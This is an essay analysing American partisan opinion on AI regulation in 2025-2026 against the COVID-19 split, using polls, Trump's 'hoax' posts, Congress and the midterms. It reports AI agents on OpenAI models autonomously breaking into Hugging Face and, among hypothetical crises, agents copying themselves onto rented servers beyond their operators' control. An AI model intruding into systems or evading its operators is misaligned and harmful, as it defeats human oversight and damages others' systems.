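Opposition to data centres is the closest Democrats and Republicans come to a shared demand for a burdensome measure. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. But residents who oppose a local data centre can still use AI that runs elsewhere, so even this opposition is weak evidence that people would accept limits on their own use.

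### Federal votes and orders

Presidents of the two parties took different positions on AI before most voters did. In October 2023 Biden signed an order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, replaced it with an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

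Congress was less predictable. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. By then the ban was a funding condition under which states that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

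That vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed on a five-year version of the ban that exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. The deal then collapsed, and Cruz voted to remove the ban. Senators had been arguing over the details shortly before they voted together, as they had before the 96 to 0 vote on the CARES Act in March 2020. They also voted only to leave states free to regulate AI, not for any particular rule.

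In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* (2025). On 11 December, Trump bypassed Congress and issued an executive order against such laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it judged too onerous. The order did not itself cancel any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts (2026) notes.

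Trump reasonably argued in his order that fifty different sets of rules are hard on small companies. But the only state law he named was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results. Whether or not he meant to, he had defined the problem in the way most likely to divide the parties, since discrimination had already split legislators in Illinois and Colorado and almost stopped the Idaho bill.

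The parties were closer on the most capable models. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed requiring developers to submit these models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit models for a security review.

On 23 July three House Republicans and three House Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to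 set national rules for advanced AI*. Industry, civil society and labour groups had objected to a broader draft in June (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The July version would override fewer state laws, and some of the critics preferred it.

The sponsors avoided some of the triggers that Idaho's legislators had avoided, by focusing on transparency and catastrophe and leaving out discrimination. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, so most members of Congress had not yet had to take a position on it.

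### The comparison with March 2020

Republican and Democratic voters were closer together on AI in August 2026 than they had been on COVID-19 in March 2020. They were already 26 points apart then on whether the virus was a major threat to the population, whereas the recent gaps in general concern about AI were between 1 and 7 points. Republican leaders were also openly divided on AI. A Republican voter could follow Trump towards fewer AI rules or Hawley towards compulsory AI testing without being disloyal to the party.

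Party loyalty could still quickly come to shape opinion on AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a spring 2026 survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, and the Center presents it as a sign that AI is relatively unpolarized. But few respondents can have known much about either politician's AI policy, so many were probably just choosing their own side.

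Trust in the authorities was much lower in 2026 than in 2020. When the pandemic began, 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC. In February 2026, most people in both parties had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The poll questions differ, but officials in an AI crisis would probably start with less public trust than the CDC had.

As in March 2020, polls had not tested support for measures that would require people to give up something they use. A review before release mainly burdens companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots and 38% of workers used them for their jobs, so an emergency order to shut down a popular model would disrupt many people's work at once. In spring 2020, the partisan gap was widest in polls that mentioned the cost or length of restrictions, so the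 12-point gap on reviewing AI models before release may not predict how the parties would react to a shutdown.

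## The "hoax" dispute of September 2026 and the midterm elections

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies called for slower development of AI. On Monday 14 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, President Trump told his followers that the danger was a hoax. This episode is the closest so far to a real-world test of the comparison with COVID-19, because a president gave his supporters a clear elite cue about a threat that few of them had studied. It is a mild test, since there was no emergency that week and nobody was asking voters to give anything up.

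### The warnings and Trump's reply

The warnings followed a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents running on OpenAI's models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that gave the attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as reasons to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies "should justify recklessness". He wanted the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, also wanted more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

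Trump answered on 14 September with a long series of posts, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. That day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

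In February 2020 people could argue about what Trump had meant by "hoax". In September 2026 he applied the word directly to the danger from AI, and he listed it with older disputes in which his supporters already knew their side. A Republican who had never thought about AI safety could infer the expected position from that list.

In 2020 the people raising the alarm were mostly government scientists and Democratic politicians, whereas in 2026 the most prominent were businessmen warning about their own products. Trump treated this as suspicious and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The week before, his AI adviser, David Sacks, and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and with growing competition from open-source AI. Basu doesn't mention them offering any proof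 of coordination, but it's reasonable to ask about motives, since rules that a large company can afford may put a small one out of business.

Trump had other arguments worth considering. Huang, who knows the industry as well as anyone, also thought the risks were overblown, though his company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Share prices slipped that Monday morning at the prospect of less construction, so slowing down had a visible financial cost. Amodei's forecast also had a deadline of September 2027. If nothing like it has happened by then, sceptics will quote it for years, much as critics of the health agencies still quote the early advice on masks.

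However, Trump's administration had intervened against AI companies. ABC News reports that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He seems to have objected much less to government power over AI than to standing rules that would bind both the companies and the president.

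### Republican candidates who disagreed

Several Republicans were already campaigning on positions that Trump's posts contradicted. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, had called for a national security framework for AI and said the country should "slow down development of AI" so the government could catch up. He also wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centres in the state. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted was sponsoring a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they use. Ken Paxton, the Senate candidate in Texas, wanted limits on chatbots that talk to children, but had said nothing about the catastrophic risks that Trump was dismissing. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) set out these differences four days after the posts.

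Local opinion gave the candidates good reason to keep their distance from Trump on data centres. In late August, 51% of Americans thought building new ones was bad for the country and 20% thought it was good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). Trump had written that month that communities opposing data centres "want to be backwards and poor", which a candidate in Michigan would have found hard to repeat.

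So Republican voters heard mixed messages from their own side, as they had from some Republican governors in March 2020. Rogers's call for a slowdown similarly went against the party line once Trump had spoken, but no published poll shows who heeded it.

His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used Trump's posts against Rogers rather than welcoming the agreement. He told voters in a forum that week that "he's going to put whatever Donald Trump wants over you". Rogers had not publicly replied by the time ABC News published. El-Sayed's attack was normal campaigning, and voters could reasonably wonder whether Rogers would stand up to Trump in office. But it also made AI look like a party dispute to Michigan's voters, when the two candidates' own positions may have been fairly close. Either party can make a new issue partisan, and a challenger has little reason to avoid doing so seven weeks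 before an election.

### Whether Republican voters followed Trump

The best evidence would come from asking similar samples an identically worded question just before and just after 14 September. The Economist/YouGov polls come closest, but they sampled different groups. From 28 to 31 August, the first poll asked 1,592 adult citizens about the risks of harm from AI (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). The second, from 18 to 21 September, surveyed 1,401 registered voters (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Registered voters tend to be older and to follow politics more closely, so a change between the two polls could come from the change of sample.

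YouGov asked about the pace of AI in a survey that ended on 1 June (YouGov (2026)) and again in late July (YouGov (2026)). The AP-NORC Center asked a similar question in September, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the answers on 8 October. The poll on priorities that Fox News published in May can be compared with *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September. Its published results name no pollster, so it deserves less weight than the others. The last row comes from the September Economist/YouGov poll, as reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

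| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AP-NORC, September (Fortune) | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| Fox News, May | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
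| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

In the first three rows, the partisan gap grows from 5 points to about 25 in under four months. The gap on this question probably did grow over the summer, but the posts can't have started it. By late July, seven weeks before the posts, Republicans had already become 10 points less likely to say that AI was moving too quickly. Some of that drop may be chance, since a poll of this size contains only a few hundred Republicans. Trump had also been defending AI and attacking regulation for months, so his earlier, milder statements may already have influenced Republicans. The further widening by September comes from comparing two pollsters with different methods and slightly different wording, so it may partly reflect those differences.

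Responses to the question closest to Trump's claim followed a similar pattern. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might cause the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. That article was online by 15 September, so its survey can reflect little or no reaction to the posts. These groups are ideological, not partisan, but they overlap heavily with the parties. Conservatives' concern hardly changed in three years, and the gap opened because liberals became more worried. California's voters had divided over masks in the same way in 2020.

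This does not fit well with a simple account in which Trump talks Republicans out of their fears. Liberals may have been responding to the evidence, which had changed a great deal since 2023, or to the Trump administration's embrace of the AI companies. If they were responding to the evidence, we still have to explain why conservatives, who could read about the same cyberattack, were not.

### Agreement on safety, disagreement about the danger

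Immediately after the posts, 73% of Republicans told the unnamed pollster that they put safety first, and 18% chose innovation. The 7-point gap between the parties is nearly the same as the one Fox News found in May, although the wording differed. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These polls show no sign that Republicans abandoned the idea of safeguards because Trump had mocked it.

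But a few days later, only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats. The parties' supporters mostly agreed that safety should come first but disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Their views on stay-at-home orders had followed much the same pattern in early April 2020, and that agreement lasted only a few more weeks.

Republican support for AI safety is also lower when a question mentions a tradeoff, as in 2020. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes a May poll that asked people to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. The later question on which 73% of Republicans chose safety did not mention China.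 Trump's posts mentioned it repeatedly, and the AP-NORC poll found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think competing with countries like China was highly important. If he keeps making that argument, Republican support for safety is probably less firm than the 73% suggests.

Many Republicans may also not have received the cue by then. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 77% of Republicans approved of the job Trump was doing as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. When asked what Trump himself put first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. So more than half either did not know the president's position or had it backwards, one or two days after he called AI catastrophe a hoax. In Zaller's terms, these Republicans mostly hadn't received the message yet. They may not care enough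 to find out. A few more months of the same message, or a crisis that put AI on every news programme, could change that quickly.

None of these series can isolate the effect of the posts. Even perfectly matched polls from late August and late September would also have reflected Amodei's essay, Altman's reply and the start of the final stretch of the campaign. The posts may have affected Democrats more than Republicans, since an experiment found that Trump's endorsement of a COVID-19 vaccine in October 2020 lowered people's willingness to take it on average. To measure the effect of the posts, researchers would have to show them to a random half of a sample, as that experiment did with the endorsement.

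The polls do rule out a sudden collapse in Republican support for safeguards. They are consistent with an already growing partisan gap over the danger of AI, which Trump's posts may have widened further.

### AI in the midterm campaign

For most of the year, neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) in March, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better on the issue and 19% thought Democrats were. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies.

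By late September, Democrats were ahead on AI in some polls. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described their advantage as significant and found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, 42% of registered voters thought Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% thought Republicans would. In the same poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

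The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll does not show that Trump's posts helped them, because it is about what one would expect if people were naming the party they meant to vote for. The voters it polled preferred the Democrats on all seven issues they were asked about, and by 12 points in the vote for the House. Quinnipiac also recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which pushes the undecided towards a party. The AP-NORC poll from the same month found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

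In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that his administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). At the end of October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

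On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Dislike of Trump's position on AI may have helped them in places, particularly where data centres were a local grievance, but there is little reason to think it decided the election. Quinnipiac polled the House vote before and after the posts. The Democrats led by 49% to 38% in the poll released on 10 September and by 51% to 39% in the one released on 29 September, a one-point increase in their lead that is well within the range of chance. By then 61% of voters disapproved of Trump's overall performance, matching the worst figure Quinnipiac had ever recorded for him, and voters also had the cost of living and a war with Iran to consider.

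That steadiness is also evidence against the opposite worry, that a Republican president could rally his party by picking a fight over AI. The posts may have changed opinion about the technology, but they changed very few votes in either direction over those two weeks.

### "Joint guardrails" with China

Trump's tone changed in November, when he discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written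 statement from the talks included this.

In September Trump had said that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because his main argument against limits was that China would race ahead while America slowed down, and a limit that binds both countries avoids that problem. Altman had asked for much the same thing in the weekend post that Trump was attacking. Axios reported at the time that Trump's administration had also agreed to an AI dialogue with China, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents, in the same month as the "hoax" posts.

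President Trump has given Republican voters opposite cues on AI by using both "hoax" and "joint guardrails". When he endorsed masks in July 2020, his supporters at least knew what he wanted them to do, but nobody outside the talks knows what the joint guardrails are. He has also not withdrawn the word "hoax", so Republicans who want to follow him on AI can currently quote him in support of either side.

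The Democrats' position is also less settled than their lead in the polls suggests. During the campaign James Talarico, their Senate candidate in Texas, called for comprehensive federal guardrails but emphasized job losses and tighter export controls for AI chips most, so worry about China is not confined to Republicans. The Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse then, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act if it is still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Democratic House. A law on frontier AI will then need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override a veto.

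## Whether a sudden AI crisis would divide the parties as fast

The argument that an AI crisis would split the parties as COVID-19 did has five premises:

1. The crisis calls for costly action before anyone can be sure how serious the danger is.
2. Leaders of the two parties give opposed cues about that action.
3. Their supporters follow the cues.
4. The position becomes an identity marker, so people who change their minds look disloyal.
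5. Later evidence cannot undo the split.

Even the pandemic only partly fits the last premise. Large trials did not end the argument over hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, but vaccine trials persuaded many Democrats who had doubted the vaccines in autumn 2020. For AI, the second premise looks at least as strong as it was in 2020. The first, third and fourth look weaker, mainly because an emergency rule on AI might require very little of ordinary people.

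### Earlier comparisons between the pandemic and AI

People who worry about AI began drawing lessons from COVID-19 in its first months. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) asked what the pandemic implied for a "slow takeoff". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful to transforming the whole economy. Krakovna uses Paul Christiano's definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast, because at recent growth rates output takes more than twenty years to double.

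Krakovna concluded from COVID-19 that unless institutions improved, a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. A slow takeoff ought to give people the chance to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that the world had these chances with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Governments had experience of SARS, a related disease, but had not prepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

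Some readers doubted the analogy. One thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would be as obvious to everyone as cars are. Krakovna agreed that the match was imperfect but replied that people with robots at home might say theirs weren't trying to take over the world. Another commenter pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but fast enough for a problem that develops over years. Developers can also decide not to release a dangerous AI system, an option nobody has with a new disease. But the same commenter doubted that AI would produce one clear crisis that forced governments to decide quickly.

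A third commenter did predict that AI risk would become politicized and that dangerous AI systems would easily find human allies to obstruct a response. Krakovna later added that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters could teach them to react to larger ones.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* drew on the whole pandemic and predicted a middling outcome, in which governments would fail to ban advanced AI and people would have to live with it, as they do with the virus, and make do with partial solutions. It also predicted that misinformation would spread as soon as AI affected real politics. A commenter objected that a middling outcome would not be reassuring if everyone still died.

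Both posts are mainly about whether institutions notice a threat and act in time. They describe January and February 2020 well but explain much less about the following summer, when American officials had already acted and were losing one party's support.

### Who would bear the cost

A stay-at-home order changed almost everyone's day, whereas an emergency rule on frontier AI would first apply to a handful of companies. *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (Hanson, 2026) recounts a small example from June 2026, when the Trump administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5. Hanson, a conservative columnist, complains that AI companies and Trump's critics both objected. But few American voters had to give anything up, so supporters of either party had little to refuse. This is probably the most important difference from COVID-19,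 and it makes a fast split less likely. The difference would disappear if officials switched off a model that many people use for work.

The harm could also be harder to see than it was in 2020, which would make a split more likely. That spring, television news showed refrigerated trucks outside New York hospitals, yet many Republicans still thought the danger was exaggerated. If officials stopped a cyberattack early, there would be no damage to show on television. Voters would have to rely on other people's accounts of what had nearly happened, and many would believe their own party's.

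### How quickly leaders would take sides

The response to the breach at Hugging Face gives some evidence of how fast an AI crisis might divide the parties. Rowe (2026), in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, reported the attack on 22 July and noted that OpenAI expected more like it. Seven weeks later, one of the company's loudest critics in Congress was Josh Hawley, a Republican, who opened an investigation. According to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk. Democrats were demanding answers too, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

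Trump's "hoax" posts followed on 14 September. The next day, the conservative activist Gary Bauer asked in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) whether the alarm was "this election year's COVID". He accepted that AI had real dangers but accused Democrats of using the virus as an excuse to shut down the economy and of stoking fear again before an election. A week later, Hanson listed AI among supposed panics such as the population bomb and nuclear winter. He quoted the Republican senator John Kennedy's complaint that Democrats "clearly are trying to politicize this", which is almost what Trump had said about the coronavirus in February 2020.

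Nearly eight weeks passed before a president turned the breach into a party dispute, slightly longer than after the first American COVID case in 2020. Another AI crisis would probably become one sooner. No politician had a position on the coronavirus in January 2020, but many now have one on AI, and conservatives who resent the pandemic measures can take the word "COVID" alone as a cue. The earlier argument also helps in one way, because Republicans such as Hawley have publicly committed to AI rules and would find it awkward to drop them overnight.

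### Factions inside both parties

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the debate over AI as an argument between many competing groups, not two sides. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, identifies six groups.

| Faction | Main position or concern | Part in the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance, and regulation helps China | Funded candidates in both parties |
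| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its developers need binding rules | Funded candidates in both parties |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination | Spent nothing |
| AI Populists | Too few people control AI | Campaigned against candidates, nearly all Republicans |
| MAGA Populists | Child safety and the power of large technology companies | Voted against data centres |
| Pragmatists | The details of legislation | Worked on bills, not campaigns |

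These factions often use the same words for different things. In the September edition of Gage's guide, "safety" means preventing extinction to one faction, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the Tech Right suspects it is a way for large companies to keep out small ones. So a call for "safety" in a crisis could win wide support, then lose it once someone proposed a specific rule.

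The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides Republicans into three camps. The sceptics include Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. A small but influential group of optimists, such as David Sacks, wants to build AI as fast as possible. Most elected Republicans are in between. They don't hold strong views and usually side with the optimists. In a crisis, most Republican voters would hear whichever position these undecided politicians took, and many of the politicians would probably wait for Trump before taking one.

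Democrats are divided too. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centres, while a state senator from her party had wanted three years. Trump and Hochul had briefly sounded alike on data centres, but one burdensome measure was enough to start a party dispute among leaders. After she signed the order, a White House official said that Democrats wanted to "stifle innovation" and weaken the country's lead over China.

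Republicans who break with their party can also come under suspicion. Humans First, a group with roots in the conservative Tea Party movement, organized protests against data centres that summer. Conservative outlets disowned it and critics accused it of being a front for the left, although its spokesman had campaigned for Trump in 2016.

Divisions within the parties should slow the split between them, but perhaps not for long. In March 2020, Republican governors gave their voters a choice of positions within the party, but that choice narrowed as Trump's position hardened.

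### China and industry money

Opponents of emergency measures on AI can argue that slowing down would let China win. Few people made a similar argument against staying at home in 2020. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators divided over the same question on 30 September, at a hearing on "rogue AI" that Hawley chaired.

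Rivalry with China makes a partisan split more likely when a measure would bind only American companies. If China accepted the same limits, or if a Chinese AI system caused the crisis, the rivalry could instead bring the parties together.

Industry money is another difference, and its effect is harder to predict. No company had billions of dollars at stake in whether people wore masks, but Gage reports that AI-focused political groups had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November. Leading the Future, which is funded by technology investors and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, finished with over $20 million unspent. In a crisis, such groups could air advertisements within days.

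Much of the money goes to both parties, which gives the donors a reason to keep AI from becoming a party issue. The election results may weaken that approach. Most of the Democrats backed by Public First, a network funded largely by Anthropic, won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Every candidate the AI Populists targeted lost, and all but one were Republicans. Since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway. But Republicans might still conclude that supporting AI rules offers them little protection, and Democratic strategists might conclude that attacking Republicans over AI works.

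Campaign spending also has limited influence. Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in New York City by four points, although groups favouring AI safety rules spent $21.3 million supporting him, compared with the $8.2 million an industry group spent against him.

### Whether supporters would follow

Most Republicans still supported AI safeguards after Trump's "hoax" posts, and many have ignored his position on data centres. Trump wrote that the centres produced "LIQUID GOLD", but by Gage's count, voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump won three times, so many of his supporters probably voted against what he wanted.

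Evidence on rules for AI companies is similar. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* found that these voters preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them pay for harm. The institute has criticized Republican attempts to override state AI laws, so its survey calls for some caution. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, found that people generally put safety ahead of innovation, and that elites were less likely to do so. Many voters would therefore already favor rules when an AI crisis began, and a leader who opposed the rules would have to change those voters' minds.

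*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that on an issue this popular, support from one party does not put off the other. The post points out that many conservatives applauded the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders when he opposed Flock cameras, which track cars by their number plates. It also argues that Trump retreated on tariffs because they were unpopular, even though much of the criticism came from his opponents.

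The COVID-19 record counts against this argument, because Republicans and Democrats came to disagree about stay-at-home orders that had been popular with both. The argument is more convincing for rules on companies, because voters can keep supporting those without doing anything themselves.

### What could take the place of the mask

Masks were the pandemic's most visible precaution, and they became the clearest sign of a person's party. AI rules have no obvious equivalent, because people mostly use AI in private and a rule on its developers would give them nothing to wear or refuse in public. This makes a lasting party split less likely.

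However, the products themselves could become signs of party loyalty. In 2025 many Democrats turned against Tesla cars because Elon Musk was working for Trump, and some owners added stickers saying they had bought theirs before they knew what he was like. Musk has also promoted his chatbot, Grok, as "anti-woke" (Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). Opinions of AI companies already differ by party, so using a particular chatbot, or refusing to use any, could become a political statement.

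Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, imagines society dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and opponents who have lost work or independence because of it. This is speculation, and the two groups need not match the two parties. Disputes over data centres have already stirred strong feelings without following party lines. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won, but Republicans elsewhere were also fighting data centres.

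### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Outside researchers could check some of the most important claims about COVID-19. They caught the false hydroxychloroquine data partly because Australia published its own death counts. After an AI crisis, the best evidence might be on one company's servers, or the government might classify it.

Secrecy was already a problem after the Hugging Face breach. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, quote Hawley as writing, "The American people deserve to know the details of what went on." Liu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing, and that a legal group sued OpenAI the day before, asking a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of an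 attack may help someone repeat it. But secrecy also makes a split between the parties harder to repair, because people who distrust a company or the government have no independent record to check.

It helped that OpenAI acknowledged the breach was a serious incident, because an admission that damages the company making it is fairly easy for both parties to believe. Trump and his allies mostly disputed what the warnings about AI meant, not whether OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a company denied everything, voters might not even agree that a breach had happened.

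### Hypothetical crisis: an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure

Suppose hackers use a frontier AI model to cut off electricity in several states for a week. Millions of people would suffer, but few would have to give up much for the response. Power companies would have to disconnect or replace equipment, and AI developers might have to check who their customers were. Small software firms could lose access to models they now download freely.

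A real attack suggests that such a response need not divide the public. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a main fuel supply to the East Coast for several days after criminals attacked its computers. Republicans blamed Biden for the resulting petrol shortages, but the government issued new security rules for pipelines within three weeks. Very few voters had to comply with these rules, and they caused far less public argument than that year's vaccine rules.

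The cues would depend heavily on who had carried out the attack. Both parties would probably blame a foreign government if the evidence clearly pointed to one, but otherwise they could disagree from the first day. In December 2020, after hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to enter government networks, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia. The next day Trump suggested it might have been China and said the media were exaggerating the attack.

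Democrats might also argue that the developer should never have sold such a capable model, while the Tech Right would argue that the country needs better AI to defend itself. That dispute would mostly involve politicians and lobbyists, at least until someone proposed a rule that would take away something voters use.

### Hypothetical crisis: an AI agent outside its operators' control

Suppose a group of AI agents copies itself onto thousands of rented servers and its developer cannot stop it. Officials ask cloud companies to switch off large parts of their networks and cannot say for how long. The cloud companies would lose money first, but hospitals, shops, banks and people working from home depend on the same networks. Of the three crises, this one is closest to March 2020, because the response would burden almost everyone before most people had seen any harm from the agents.

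Trump's response would matter most. Democrats would immediately quote his claim that AI taking over the world was a hoax. If he repeated it while Democrats were demanding a shutdown, the parties might divide within days. But he could also order the shutdown himself and present it as strong leadership. He changed his position on masks within weeks, and his administration has already restricted one of Anthropic's models.

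If Trump did order a shutdown, Republican voters would hear the same advice from him and from AI sceptics such as Hawley. Democrats might then doubt the order. They could suspect him of punishing companies he disliked, just as many distrusted a vaccine he was promoting before the 2020 election. So a fast split is quite likely in this crisis, but it is hard to say which party would be more cautious.

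Making the developer pay might be less divisive. At his hearing, Hawley described liability as "if you break it, you pay for it", and many Democrats would agree. But that would settle only who paid afterwards, and would not help officials persuade people to accept another week without their usual services.

### Hypothetical crisis: sudden mass job losses

If large employers cut two million office jobs in three months and said that AI could now do the work, Congress would probably begin with relief payments, whose cost falls on taxpayers in general. The parties would probably agree on these fairly easily, as they did in March 2020.

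Agreement would be harder on measures to save the jobs. The September edition of Gage's guide mentions a "token tax", a proposed charge on AI use named after the small pieces of text that language models process. AI companies and businesses that use AI would pay it first and try to pass the cost on to customers. The parties already disagree about taxes and regulation, so this split would follow existing divisions and depend less on new cues.

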